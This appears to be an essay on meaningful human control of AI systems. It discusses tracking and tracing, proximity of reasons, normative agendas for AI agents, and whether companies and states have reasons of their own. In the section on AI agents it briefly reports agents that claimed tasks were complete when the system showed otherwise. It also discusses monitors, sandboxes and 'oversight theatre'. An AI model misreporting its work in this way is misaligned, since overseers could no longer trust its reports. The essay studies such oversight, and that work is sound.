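# Companies, States and Societies as Controllers of AI Systems under the Tracking and Tracing Criteria

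## What do tracking and tracing require of a controller?

Meaningful human control is control that keeps humans morally responsible for what an automated system does. The phrase became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once someone has launched them. Campaigners, scholars and many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one with two conditions, meant for cars and care robots as well as weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one human to understand the system and to understand that others may hold them responsible for it.

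A controller is an agent that has meaningful control over a system. People usually picture a controller as a single person, such as a driver, a commander or an engineer. But companies build and run many of these systems, and states regulate and buy them, which raises the question of whether a company or a state can be a controller in its own right. The answer depends on what the tracking and tracing conditions require.

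### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps. He assumes that nobody can justly bear responsibility without control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator, and with it responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw.

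A machine that keeps learning in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses that record to steer. When it falls into a hole, the operator on Earth has given no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. In another of his examples, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warning, but he calls this a different point. The two points are more closely related when companies are considered as controllers, because putting a learning machine on the market is the sort of decision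 a company makes.

Philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps exist. As Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the theory of meaningful human control is neutral in that dispute. Under the theory, designers should establish clear lines of responsibility whether or not such gaps exist.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why it is not enough to put a human "in the loop" to approve what the machine does or stop it. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter most morally. They may lack information or options, as when their only job is to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose deliberate act affects the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Blaming such a person is unfair, and courts may find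 the blame hard to enforce. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in crisis management, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, in which the operator nearest the machine absorbs the blame for failures that the wider system of people and technology produced.

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, make the remedy weaker still. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good local reason for declining each meeting. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, a pattern the leader would reject if she saw it. Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of delegating, and checking the totals periodically is too coarse to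 protect what she cares about. The paper concludes that some of the oversight has to happen before the agent acts.

### From one mind to a system

To explain what control requires, if not presence in the loop, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will, particularly *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causal explanations. Compatibilism is useful here because it does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape causation. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility for it at once.

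Fischer and Ravizza look at the process in a person that leads to an action, which they call the mechanism. The person has *guidance control* over the action when the mechanism meets two conditions:

- It is moderately reasons-responsive. Given strong reasons to act otherwise, it would recognise them and lead the person to act on them, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but stays indoors, fails here, because the phobia blocks a reason that he recognises.
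- It is the agent's own, in that the agent has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world, she sees that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and she holds both views on appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she has chosen a random procedure and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition, even if her behaviour responds to reasons very well.

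Fischer and Ravizza meant their two conditions, reasons-responsiveness and ownership, for individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think that the mind extends into tools and surroundings, and they count an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander, the interface she reads and the drone she sends out then belong to one mechanism. The two conditions apply to that whole mechanism, with reasons-responsiveness becoming tracking and ownership becoming tracing.

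In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a single person has the reasons, owns the mechanism and bears the responsibility. When the theory is extended to a system of many people, one person may supply the reasons while another understands the machine and a third expects the blame. The definitions of tracking and tracing don't require the human who satisfies tracing to be the one whose reasons the system tracks.

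### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The condition applies however many layers of software, devices and people lie between the human and the final effect.

To make "responsive" precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when P is true, S believes it, and two conditionals hold:

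- If P were false, S would not believe P.
- If P were true, S would believe P.

The tracking conditionals concern what would happen in other circumstances, so being right by luck does not satisfy them. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

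Suppose a military commander relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. The tracking condition also covers reasons, so the system's behaviour must be such that it would differ accordingly if the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people were different. Systems that work by probabilities can meet the condition without being perfect, and people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

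A classifier that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can do well and still fail to track. The case comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 pictures, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" everywhere else, whatever the animal looked like. To track wolves, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, a classifier would have to satisfy three conditions:

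1. Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If it were shown an animal that is not a wolf, in snow or on grass or in a great variety of other settings, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If it were shown a wolf in any of that variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

A classifier that follows the snow meets the first condition as long as the wolves stand in snow. It fails the second when shown a husky in snow and the third when shown a wolf on grass. Two of the ten results that the experimenters showed their subjects were wrong, although in the philosophers' retelling the classifier sorts new pictures without error. The philosophical point still holds, because a classifier could sort all the available pictures correctly by following the snow.

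The experiment also suggests how easily people miss this. The 27 subjects were graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Before they saw any explanation of the classifier's choices, 10 of them trusted it and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the answer, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The sample is small, but any controller faces the same difficulty, however large it is. A company that judges its system by results alone cannot tell whether the system follows the company's reasons or something that has so far coincided with them.

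Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more than the tank contains. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the bias, but not for a new crew whom nobody has told. An organisation could therefore lose tracking through staff turnover, even if nobody changes the device.

### Tracing

The word "tracing" comes from a familiar idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace responsibility for the crash back to the earlier choice to drink. With complex technology, responsibility may trace to someone other than the operator. A pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check, he may be responsible for a later collision that he could no longer prevent.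 But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they failed to do their part and he did his, the responsibility traces to them.

From this Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive their second condition. A system is under meaningful human control only if there is at least one human agent, somewhere in its design history or its use, who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
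- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may rightly blame them, or respond to them morally in some other way, on account of the system's effects and of their own role.

A single person must simultaneously understand the system and recognize their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume that falls to the commanders. The commanders know the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Between them, the two groups have all the required understanding, and nobody means any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still find a responsibility gap because no individual has both parts of that understanding.

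Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about whether this individual must have an expert's grasp of the system's inner logic or need only know how it typically behaves, so that the condition can fit different settings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the lenient-sounding phrase "in a position to understand" strictly. A military commander would have to weigh, among other things, the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the robustness of its software against tampering, and the training of its operators. They doubt that a rule telling commanders to do all this makes them able to do it. They say something similar about part (b), where control may be missing, however strict the legal duty, if commanders do not feel that the machine's actions are theirs. They are this strict because tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody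 along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to find a culprit afterwards.

### Who may be a controller

Under the 2018 paper's definition of tracking, the only restriction on the agents whose reasons count is that they be human, so they need not be operating the machine. A system may sometimes fail to follow its operator and still be under meaningful human control, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. For instance, an automated car should obey the traffic rules that society has set through the public authority, and perhaps should ignore a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

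The controllers also do not have to be close to the event. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can run through procedures, such as the steps by which NATO commanders approve targets, and that a person's place in a recognised structure of duties helps determine whether that person is in control. They doubt only that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. This fits the idea of organisations as controllers, since an organisation is largely a structure of duties and procedures. But legislators and policy-makers are people who hold an office, so showing that a legislator's reasons guide a car does not yet show that the state's reasons do.

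The controllers need not be good. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. In the 2018 account, the system then meets both conditions, because it does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Finding that a company or government controls its AI system therefore would not show that the company or government is good.

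This is in slight tension with the demand that systems respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, because the commander's reasons are bad and the law's are surely relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant that "relevant" is normative, and that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Baum and colleagues say that the original framework leaves open which reasons of which agents a system ought to track, and that the substance of control depends on the answer.

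### Criteria of degree, and controllers larger than a person

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio 2019; in print 2020) takes up that open question for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. The earlier paper had used the two conditions, tracking and tracing, to describe the ideal. Because engineers and policy-makers need to compare and improve imperfect systems, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the conditions as *criteria*, which measure how far a system is under meaningful human control and give designers a goal.

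Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main case makes the change from strict conditions to criteria look sensible. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car did respond to some of his reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not respond to his wider intention to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and had no way to cope with a driver who did not react to its warnings. A strict condition forces a single verdict on such a car, whereas a criterion lets us say which of the driver's reasons it tracked. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also speak of tracing by degrees, since a driver may have had too little training or may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the name "autopilot". Degrees fit tracing less neatly, though, because the requirement that at least one human have the necessary understanding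 is either met or not, even if understanding itself comes in degrees.

This paper introduces companies and states into the theory. The authors write that several agents can have meaningful control over one system, and that so can "supraindividual agents, such as a company, a given society or a state". They state this in one sentence and don't argue for it separately. The claim leads into their proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Support for the claim has to come from nearby remarks that roads and traffic norms reflect the intentions of designers, policy-makers or even society, and that a government expresses its reasons through laws.

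The literature on collective intentionality, the capacity of several people to intend or believe something together, addresses whether a society or a company can literally have intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio assert that supra-individual agents can be controllers, but they postpone the theory of what such agents are. In a footnote one page earlier, attached to a remark about norms as reasons for action, they acknowledge that the subject of collective intentionality arises and say they leave it aside for lack of space.

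The sentence about companies, societies and states comes from a discussion of tracking, but meaningful human control also requires tracing. The 2018 definition of tracing refers to human persons and at least one human agent, and the paper explains the purpose of tracing in terms of individual humans along the chain. The later paper also refers to human agents in its definition. It mentions groups only in passing, when it says that the understanding and the sense of responsibility should belong to the same "(group of) persons". Others have since used looser wording. For example, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* allows "a responsible human or institution" to do the understanding in its glossary definition, but doesn't explain how an institution understands anything. If a company's aims shape what its system does, but no single employee both understands the system and expects to answer for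 it, it is unclear whether the company controls the system or nobody does.

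## How can people far from the machine guide what it does?

A company's directors don't drive the cars it sells, and a legislature doesn't know which street any given car is on. If a company or a state is a controller, its reasons have to influence what the machine does from a distance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built their proximity scale to describe how that can happen, combining a model from traffic psychology with several ideas from the philosophy of action.

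### From the brake pedal to the statute book

The traffic psychologist John Michon (1985) divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level the driver plans the trip, at the tactical level she overtakes or merges, and at the operational level she steers and brakes. The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones. An automated car can take over the two lower levels and leave the planning to the driver.

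As an account of control, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think, Michon's model asks too little. It would put a person in control because the car goes roughly where she wants, even if she has no idea how. It would also put software in control of the brakes in the same sense as a human, although, they write, only humans can be responsible for a technical system's mistakes. (That remark sits awkwardly with their own claim that a company can be a controller.)

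Michael Bratman's work on planning explains how a decision can govern a movement made hours later. He distinguishes intentions about what one is doing now from intentions about the future, which Alfred Mele calls *proximal* and *distal* intentions. A distal intention usually belongs to a larger plan. It resists reconsideration and rules out other intentions that don't fit it, so someone who has decided to drive home need not reconsider her destination at every junction. Michon's strategic level corresponds to distal intentions and his operational level to proximal ones.

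Joseph Raz (1975) added norms. A rule, much like a plan, structures the intentions closer to the act. This extends the scale beyond a single person, because someone else usually made the rule. It also makes it ambiguous whose reasons are meant. In Raz's sense, a speed limit is a reason for the driver who obeys it, whereas Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also treat laws as expressing the government's own reasons. The driver's reason is that this is the limit, while the government's may be that fewer children should die on the road, and a car could respond to either reason without responding to the other.

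Suppose a car steers right. The driver wanted to leave the motorway, because she wanted to go home, because she wanted an early night, because she wanted to do well at work the next day. Each explanation is correct, and each includes the one before it. Donald Davidson's "accordion effect", a name he took from Joel Feinberg, allows all these reasons to explain the action together. The explanation can also extend to the engineers who designed the steering and the authority that built the exit.

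The accordion effect, by which we describe an action in terms of its consequences, can credit a distant agent with too much control, though. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, lights the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He did alert the prowler, but his reasons don't explain it. Similarly, a company may have brought about what its car did even though the car didn't follow any of the company's reasons. A causal contribution isn't enough for tracking, which requires that the distant agent's reasons explain the behaviour.

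### What proximity measures

Proximity depends on time and complexity. A proximal reason, such as wanting to brake now, is close to the system's action, explains it in detail and usually can't be broken down further. A distal reason is more general and is made up of simpler ones. For example, going home consists of taking this road, turning here and slowing there, and the wish to go home affects the car only through such steps.

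A person can have a distal reason without having any of the proximal ones. A bus passenger intends to reach a certain place by a certain time but has no intentions about lanes or gears. A ministry that wants fewer road deaths is in the same position, provided that somebody or something else determines the steps needed to achieve that goal.

Only the order of reasons on the proximity scale matters, not their absolute distance from the system's behavior. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to someone on Earth who intends to steer away from a crater. The response comes about 14 minutes late, but that intention is still the most proximal one in the system. The scale is continuous, and classes such as "plans" and "norms" are convenient labels for regions of it.

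A reason's distance in time does not always match its complexity. A speed limit may be decades old, which makes it distal, but its content is as simple as anything a driver intends. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say only that distal reasons are *usually* more complex, so a few important reasons have no obvious place on the scale.

### Which agents hold which reasons

On this scale, drivers and other users typically hold the reasons nearest to the behaviour, designers hold reasons somewhere in the middle, and governments hold some of the furthest. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, suggests that control over an automated car may be spread among government, regulators, manufacturers and driver. The car's design determines whether it responds more to the driver's proximal reasons or to the distal reasons of the other parties.

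In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) applied the scale to answers from 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers identified 13 kinds of reason in the answers, including safety, legal compliance, comfort and fairness, and linked each one, level by level, to the agents it mainly concerned.

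A single kind of reason often involved several agents. For legal compliance, lawmakers define the rules, other road users judge compliance from visible conduct such as keeping in lane, and designers build the rules into the car. Designers appeared at the moral, strategic and operational levels, so they don't occupy a single point on the scale. The list of agents also includes lawmakers, occupants, the general public and local communities, but the manufacturer appears only through its designers, not as an organisation.

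The interviews are weak evidence that the scale is correct, because the researchers used it to guide their coding of the answers and sometimes inferred reasons that no expert had stated. The interviews do suggest that the scale is usable, and that assigning just one agent to each position on it would be too simple.

### How a distant reason reaches the machine

A machine can respond to a distant agent's reasons without recognising them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the people, roads and institutions around a car as parts of the system, and any of these parts can respond to those reasons. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George on how manufacturers, road authorities and regulators can keep humans in control, describes several ways distant agents can guide the system.

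People far from the machine can guide it most directly through its design. If a car's sensors work poorly in low light, its designers can restrict its operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself, to sufficient daylight. The law can then support the restriction by prohibiting automated driving outside that domain. A manufacturer that wants its cars to drive more cautiously can send them a software update that lowers their top speed and increases their following distance.

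People can guide a machine through infrastructure without addressing anyone in particular. For example, a road authority can use good road markings to keep automated cars where it wants them. People can also guide a machine by training its operator. Calvert and colleagues call a refresher course a "distal" update of the driver, to distinguish it from what the driver or the software learns from experience on the road.

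They also describe a car that has stopped behind double-parked vehicles because its settings don't allow it to cross the solid centre line. A traffic management centre reviews the situation and permits the car to cross. The centre may belong to a public authority, but its instruction is about as proximal as a driver's, so institutions aren't inherently distal. A company that can stop its whole fleet at once can also act on proximal reasons, and an agent's place on the scale depends only on the reasons it *typically* holds.

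Most of these routes pass through other people. A legislature's reason may have to go through a regulator, a manufacturer, a programmer and a software update before any car behaves differently, and it can get lost at each step. If it does reach the car, it can continue to affect how the car behaves after the legislature has changed its mind.

### When the speed limit falls

Suppose a city lowers the speed limit on its residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h. One automated car receives the city's current limits, while another has the old limit fixed in its software. Before the change, both drive at 50 on a clear street. Afterward, the first drives at 30 and the second still drives at 50.

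The tracking test, which Baum and colleagues take from the original theory, requires behaviour to change when the reason changes. The second car fails this test. It also failed the day before, when its driving was legal, because it would already have ignored a new limit. An inspector who checked only whether the cars were keeping to the limit that day would have passed both.

A third car makes the difference between obeying and tracking plainer. Its maker has capped it at 30 everywhere.

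| Car | Speed if the limit is 50 | Speed if the limit is 30 | Obeys the limit? | Tracks the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the city's changes | 50 | 30 | Always | Yes |
| Keeps the old limit of 50 | 50 | 50 | Only while the limit is 50 | No |
| Never exceeds 30 | 30 | 30 | Always | No |

The capped car never breaks either limit, but the city has no influence over it. The frozen car carries out a decision of the city's, and the accordion still stretches back to the council that chose 50, but the council can no longer use that car to do anything else. Obeying a frozen rule connects a car to only one past decision. To track the rule-maker, the car would also have to follow the decisions the rule-maker might have made instead.

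The test needs some care. The frozen car might slow down after the change only because the traffic around it has slowed, just as the wolf classifier gave right answers because of the snow. Testing on an empty street would show whether this is the reason. But if an attentive driver sees the new sign and brakes, the system of car and driver would track the city even though the software doesn't, for as long as drivers keep paying attention.

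Delay also affects control. If the manufacturer updates its maps twice a year, its cars may follow an outdated speed limit for months. The Mars example shows that a delay leaves the order of reasons intact, but not that it is harmless to control. A fourteen-minute delay is tolerable for a slow vehicle on an empty planet, but too long for a city that has just closed a street for an emergency.

A car can track a city's speed limit without tracking the reason for it. If the city set the limit at 30 to protect children, a car that drives at exactly 30 past a crowd of children on an icy road follows the rule but doesn't respond to the city's reason for it. Designers also need a policy for cases where reasons conflict.

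### Giving a model its reasons in writing

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this general kind on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They adapted a real case in which a Tesla in self-driving mode stayed behind a cyclist for a long time because double solid lines prohibited crossing into the visibly empty opposite lane. Most of the experts they relied on recommended overtaking anyway.

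The researchers gave three GPT-4.1 models, no longer the newest at the time, a description of the scene and an image from a simulator. Some prompts also included a written policy that listed 13 kinds of reason, put avoiding physical harm first and told the model how to weigh the rest. No model overtook in any run without the policy. With it, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also asked it to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook with the policy alone, but did so in 8 of 30 runs when also asked to reason step by step. A written policy can therefore change a model's decisions, but how much depends on the model.

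The researchers then added an oncoming vehicle, varied the situation, and fitted a statistical model to the largest model's decisions. When the time to a collision with that vehicle rose from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, the predicted chance of overtaking rose from 12.4 to 74.3 per cent, as one would hope. A passenger in a hurry lowered the chance to 5.6 per cent, which the researchers had not expected. An instruction to explain the decision in only a few sentences lowered it to 0.2 per cent, although the length of an explanation is no reason for or against overtaking a cyclist. A system that tracks reasons should respond to changes in those reasons and not to irrelevant changes, and the largest model did this only in part.

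This experiment also differs from the speed-limit test because the researchers compared the full policy with no policy and never altered its content. Their result shows that having the policy made a difference. To test whether the model tracks whoever writes the policy, one would have to rewrite it, for example by ranking legality above efficiency, and see whether the driving changes to match.

### An agenda for AI agents

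AI agents make the written route more important. When a manager delegates to a human assistant, many of her distal reasons travel without anyone writing them down: the assistant picks them up through professional training, office habits and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that none of these channels is reliable with an AI agent. The principal, meaning the person who delegates, therefore has to set out her distal reasons explicitly before the agent starts. They call the result a *normative agenda*, and it has four kinds of content:

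- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which of them take priority;
- the limits of its authority, such as the data and tools it may use;
- the values and commitments it should weigh where the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter to a human.

In one example, a research-group leader has an agent that handles her correspondence, and the agenda might include confidentiality for unpublished work and a commitment to supervising students. The agenda can't be a closed list of rules, because no principal can foresee every exception. For instance, the agent is normally allowed to decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

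So she revises the agenda in rounds: she specifies it, the agent works under it, and she inspects the record and changes the agenda. When she sees that a week of individually sensible refusals has shut out her students, she may discover that supervision matters more to her than she had specified. Her changes then have to reach the agent in time. If they arrive so late that her next inspection covers behaviour from before the revision, she is in the same position as the city with its half-yearly map updates.

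An agent may not follow the agenda written for it, so Baum and colleagues also rely on training that makes the agent responsive, limits inside its decision process, and outside safeguards such as sandboxes and monitors. They cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who catalogued eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents. Some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on inspecting records. Baum and colleagues also concede that agendas and inspections can become "oversight theatre", producing paperwork without influencing the agent. They conclude that people should put off deploying high-risk agents that need this kind of oversight if current technology can't support it.

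### Could an organisation set the agenda?

Baum and colleagues write about a single human principal and say their account does not extend to an institution without further work. They see the obstacle in the analysis of responsibility, which makes the principal answerable for harm even when she is not at fault. The European Union's AI Act also gives individuals a distinct role. It places duties on the deployer of a high-risk system, which may well be an organisation, but requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary skills.

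Part of Baum and colleagues' argument still applies to organisations. Some reasons, such as the reason to prevent suffering, apply to everyone, so tracking them doesn't show who controls a system. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter an agenda through the principal's roles. The group leader has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor as a supervisor. Organisations also have roles, such as employer, contractor and licence holder. They also supply much of what an individual principal writes, since a corporate data-handling policy or a funder's confidentiality clause limits what she can put in her agenda.

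Inspection is harder to transfer to an organisation. It works for the group leader because she can look at the pattern of refusals and recognise that she would never have wanted it. An organisation needs a procedure for this, such as a review board that can find a pattern unacceptable and order a change. Without one, each person who reads the logs will apply their own view of what the organisation cares about, and those views may differ.

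The speed-limit test can help here if we apply it to the agenda itself. First, we change the company's policy while keeping the same manager in charge, and check whether the agenda changes. Then we keep the policy, replace the manager, and check whether the agenda stays the same. If it changes with every new manager, the agent is tracking managers. If it follows the policy from one manager to the next, the agent is tracking something the company has decided, although we would still have to show that a company can have reasons of its own.

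## Do companies and states have reasons of their own?

If an AI system keeps following a company's policy when the managers change, it tracks the company's reasons only if a company can have reasons. Philosophers who think companies can have reasons call them *group agents*, meaning organised collectives whose procedures give them their own beliefs, aims and decisions. If these philosophers are wrong, a car that seems to respond to its manufacturer actually responds to certain people who work there, and the manufacturer itself is not a controller. The same applies to states.

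### From organisation charts to group agents

The philosopher Peter French located a company's intentions in what he called its *corporate internal decision structure*. This consists of an organisation chart, which lays out positions and levels of authority, and the rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Suppose one director approves a better rain sensor because he likes the supplier, and another because she wants the meeting to end. If the proposal came up through the proper channels, and the written case for it was that the sensor prevents collisions, then on French's account the company bought the sensor to prevent collisions, even though neither director voted for that reason.

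*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has representations of how things are, representations of how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. The definition does not require an agent to be human, and a company with a market forecast, a sales target and staff seems to qualify.

List argues that if we can't explain a collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one, much as we have for believing in gravity. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states, as when they model the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List offers this argument in reply to the objection that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" may only be shorthand for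 what its managers, board or shareholders intend. The argument covers firms and states, but not the pedestrians on a street, or workers on strike, who act together while remaining separate agents.

How much this proves depends on whether we need the group agent to explain what a company does. An economist may treat a firm as one decision-maker for convenience and still think that a full account would mention only people. List and Philip Pettit strengthen the argument by identifying cases in which adding up the members' views, issue by issue, gives the wrong answer about what the company thinks.

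### Three directors and a driving update

Suppose the three directors of a carmaker have agreed to release a driving update only if it is safe in rain (P) and rain is within its permitted conditions (Q). Director A accepts both, B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q.

| Director | Safe in rain (P)? | Rain permitted (Q)? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
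| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. By two to one, the board holds that the update is safe in rain, that rain is permitted, and that the company should not release the update. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Most of the judges may find that the defendant's negligence caused an injury, and most may find that the defendant had a duty of care, yet most may also find the defendant not liable.

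Under what Pettit calls the premise-centred procedure, the board votes on P and Q and derives its decision about the release from the results. In that case, the company releases the update. Under the conclusion-centred procedure, the board votes only on the release, and the company withholds the update. The directors believe the same things in both cases, so nobody could work out the company's decision from their beliefs without knowing the procedure.

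The procedure also determines how the company's decision responds when a single director has a change of mind:

| | Company votes on P and Q | Company votes on release |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | Release | No release |
| B stops believing that the update is safe in rain | No release | No release |
| C starts believing that the update is safe in rain | Release | Release |

B's loss of confidence reverses the decision of a company that votes on P and Q, but makes no difference to one that votes on the release. The opposite is true of C. If software that sends updates to the fleet is meant to follow the company's reasons, it should withdraw the update once B has changed sides in the company that votes on P and Q. In the other company, the software should ignore B's doubts because they are not the company's.

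A board can also keep its vote against release and give up P or Q. If it gives up P, the engineers have a fault to fix. If it gives up Q, the software may be good, and the remedy is to restrict when cars may use it. A system given only the board's vote against release couldn't determine whether the company wanted the software fixed or its use restricted.

Pettit has a starker example, in which three employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company makes the sacrifice. "The company thinks the sacrifice worthwhile" can't be shorthand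 for what its members think, because none of them thinks so.

The difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for deciding logically connected issues can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent individual views;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each issue by the same rule, from the members' views on that issue alone;
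- always produce a complete and consistent set of group views.

A company can avoid contradictions by requiring larger majorities, but then it often has no view. With three connected issues, the majority must exceed two-thirds, which means unanimity on a board of three. The carmaker's directors aren't unanimous about anything in the first table. The usual remedy is to drop the issue-by-issue rule and let the group's view on one issue depend on its views on others.

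### Is there really a further agent?

Anthony Quinton had defended the simplest form of the individualist position. He held that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit replies that an agent has to keep its beliefs, aims and actions in reasonable order over time, and a group that always adopts the current majority view can't be relied on to do so. A group with a purpose will accumulate past judgements that bear on new ones. If it contradicts them whenever the majority votes that way, it will neither achieve its purpose nor keep anyone's trust, so it comes under pressure to impose consistency on itself, even against its members' views. Once a group imposes this consistency, Pettit sees no good reason to deny that it is a subject distinct from its members. He grants that it is an unusual one, without perception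 or memory of its own and with opinions only on matters that concern its purpose.

The dilemma assumes, though, that members vote for what they believe. B and C both oppose the release. If the board votes on P and Q, B can block the update by voting against P despite believing it, and C can do the same with Q. The update is then not released, just as if the board had voted on the release itself. The outcome is explained by what B and C wanted, and the procedure seems to have made no difference.

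Tactical voting can even lead a group to record a belief that none of its members holds. Suppose all three directors believed the update was safe in rain, but B and C wanted to delay it for commercial reasons. The board could resolve by two to one that it was unsafe, and any system that relied on the resolution would be using a false record of what the directors believed. List and Pettit have suggested encouraging an ethos in which members approve of honest voting, but they admit that it is hard to see how to create one.

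This objection is most persuasive when applied to a small board whose members can guess each other's votes. In a large company, test engineers may certify the software while lawyers interpret the permit, and neither group may know what the other will answer or how the board will use their answers, so both have less opportunity to work backwards from the outcome they want. The objection is a reason for companies to separate such judgements and for outsiders not to take a board's minutes as proof of what the company believed.

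*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* challenges the argument with a first empirical test of the claim that the dilemma commits social science to the existence of group minds. It finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It argues that the dilemma instead shows that we expect a kind of rationality from individuals that we don't expect from majority voting. If so, theories of how groups combine judgements would help us design institutions but wouldn't tell us whether group minds exist.

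Much of the tracking criterion still applies even if this is right. An individualist can agree with Pettit that the update software should respond to B's change of mind in one company and not in the other, because they can agree about what each company's procedure would produce. Designers can therefore require the system to follow the outcome of the company's procedure. Pettit and the individualist still disagree about whether the controller is the company or its members organised in a certain way.

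### Stated policy and actual incentives

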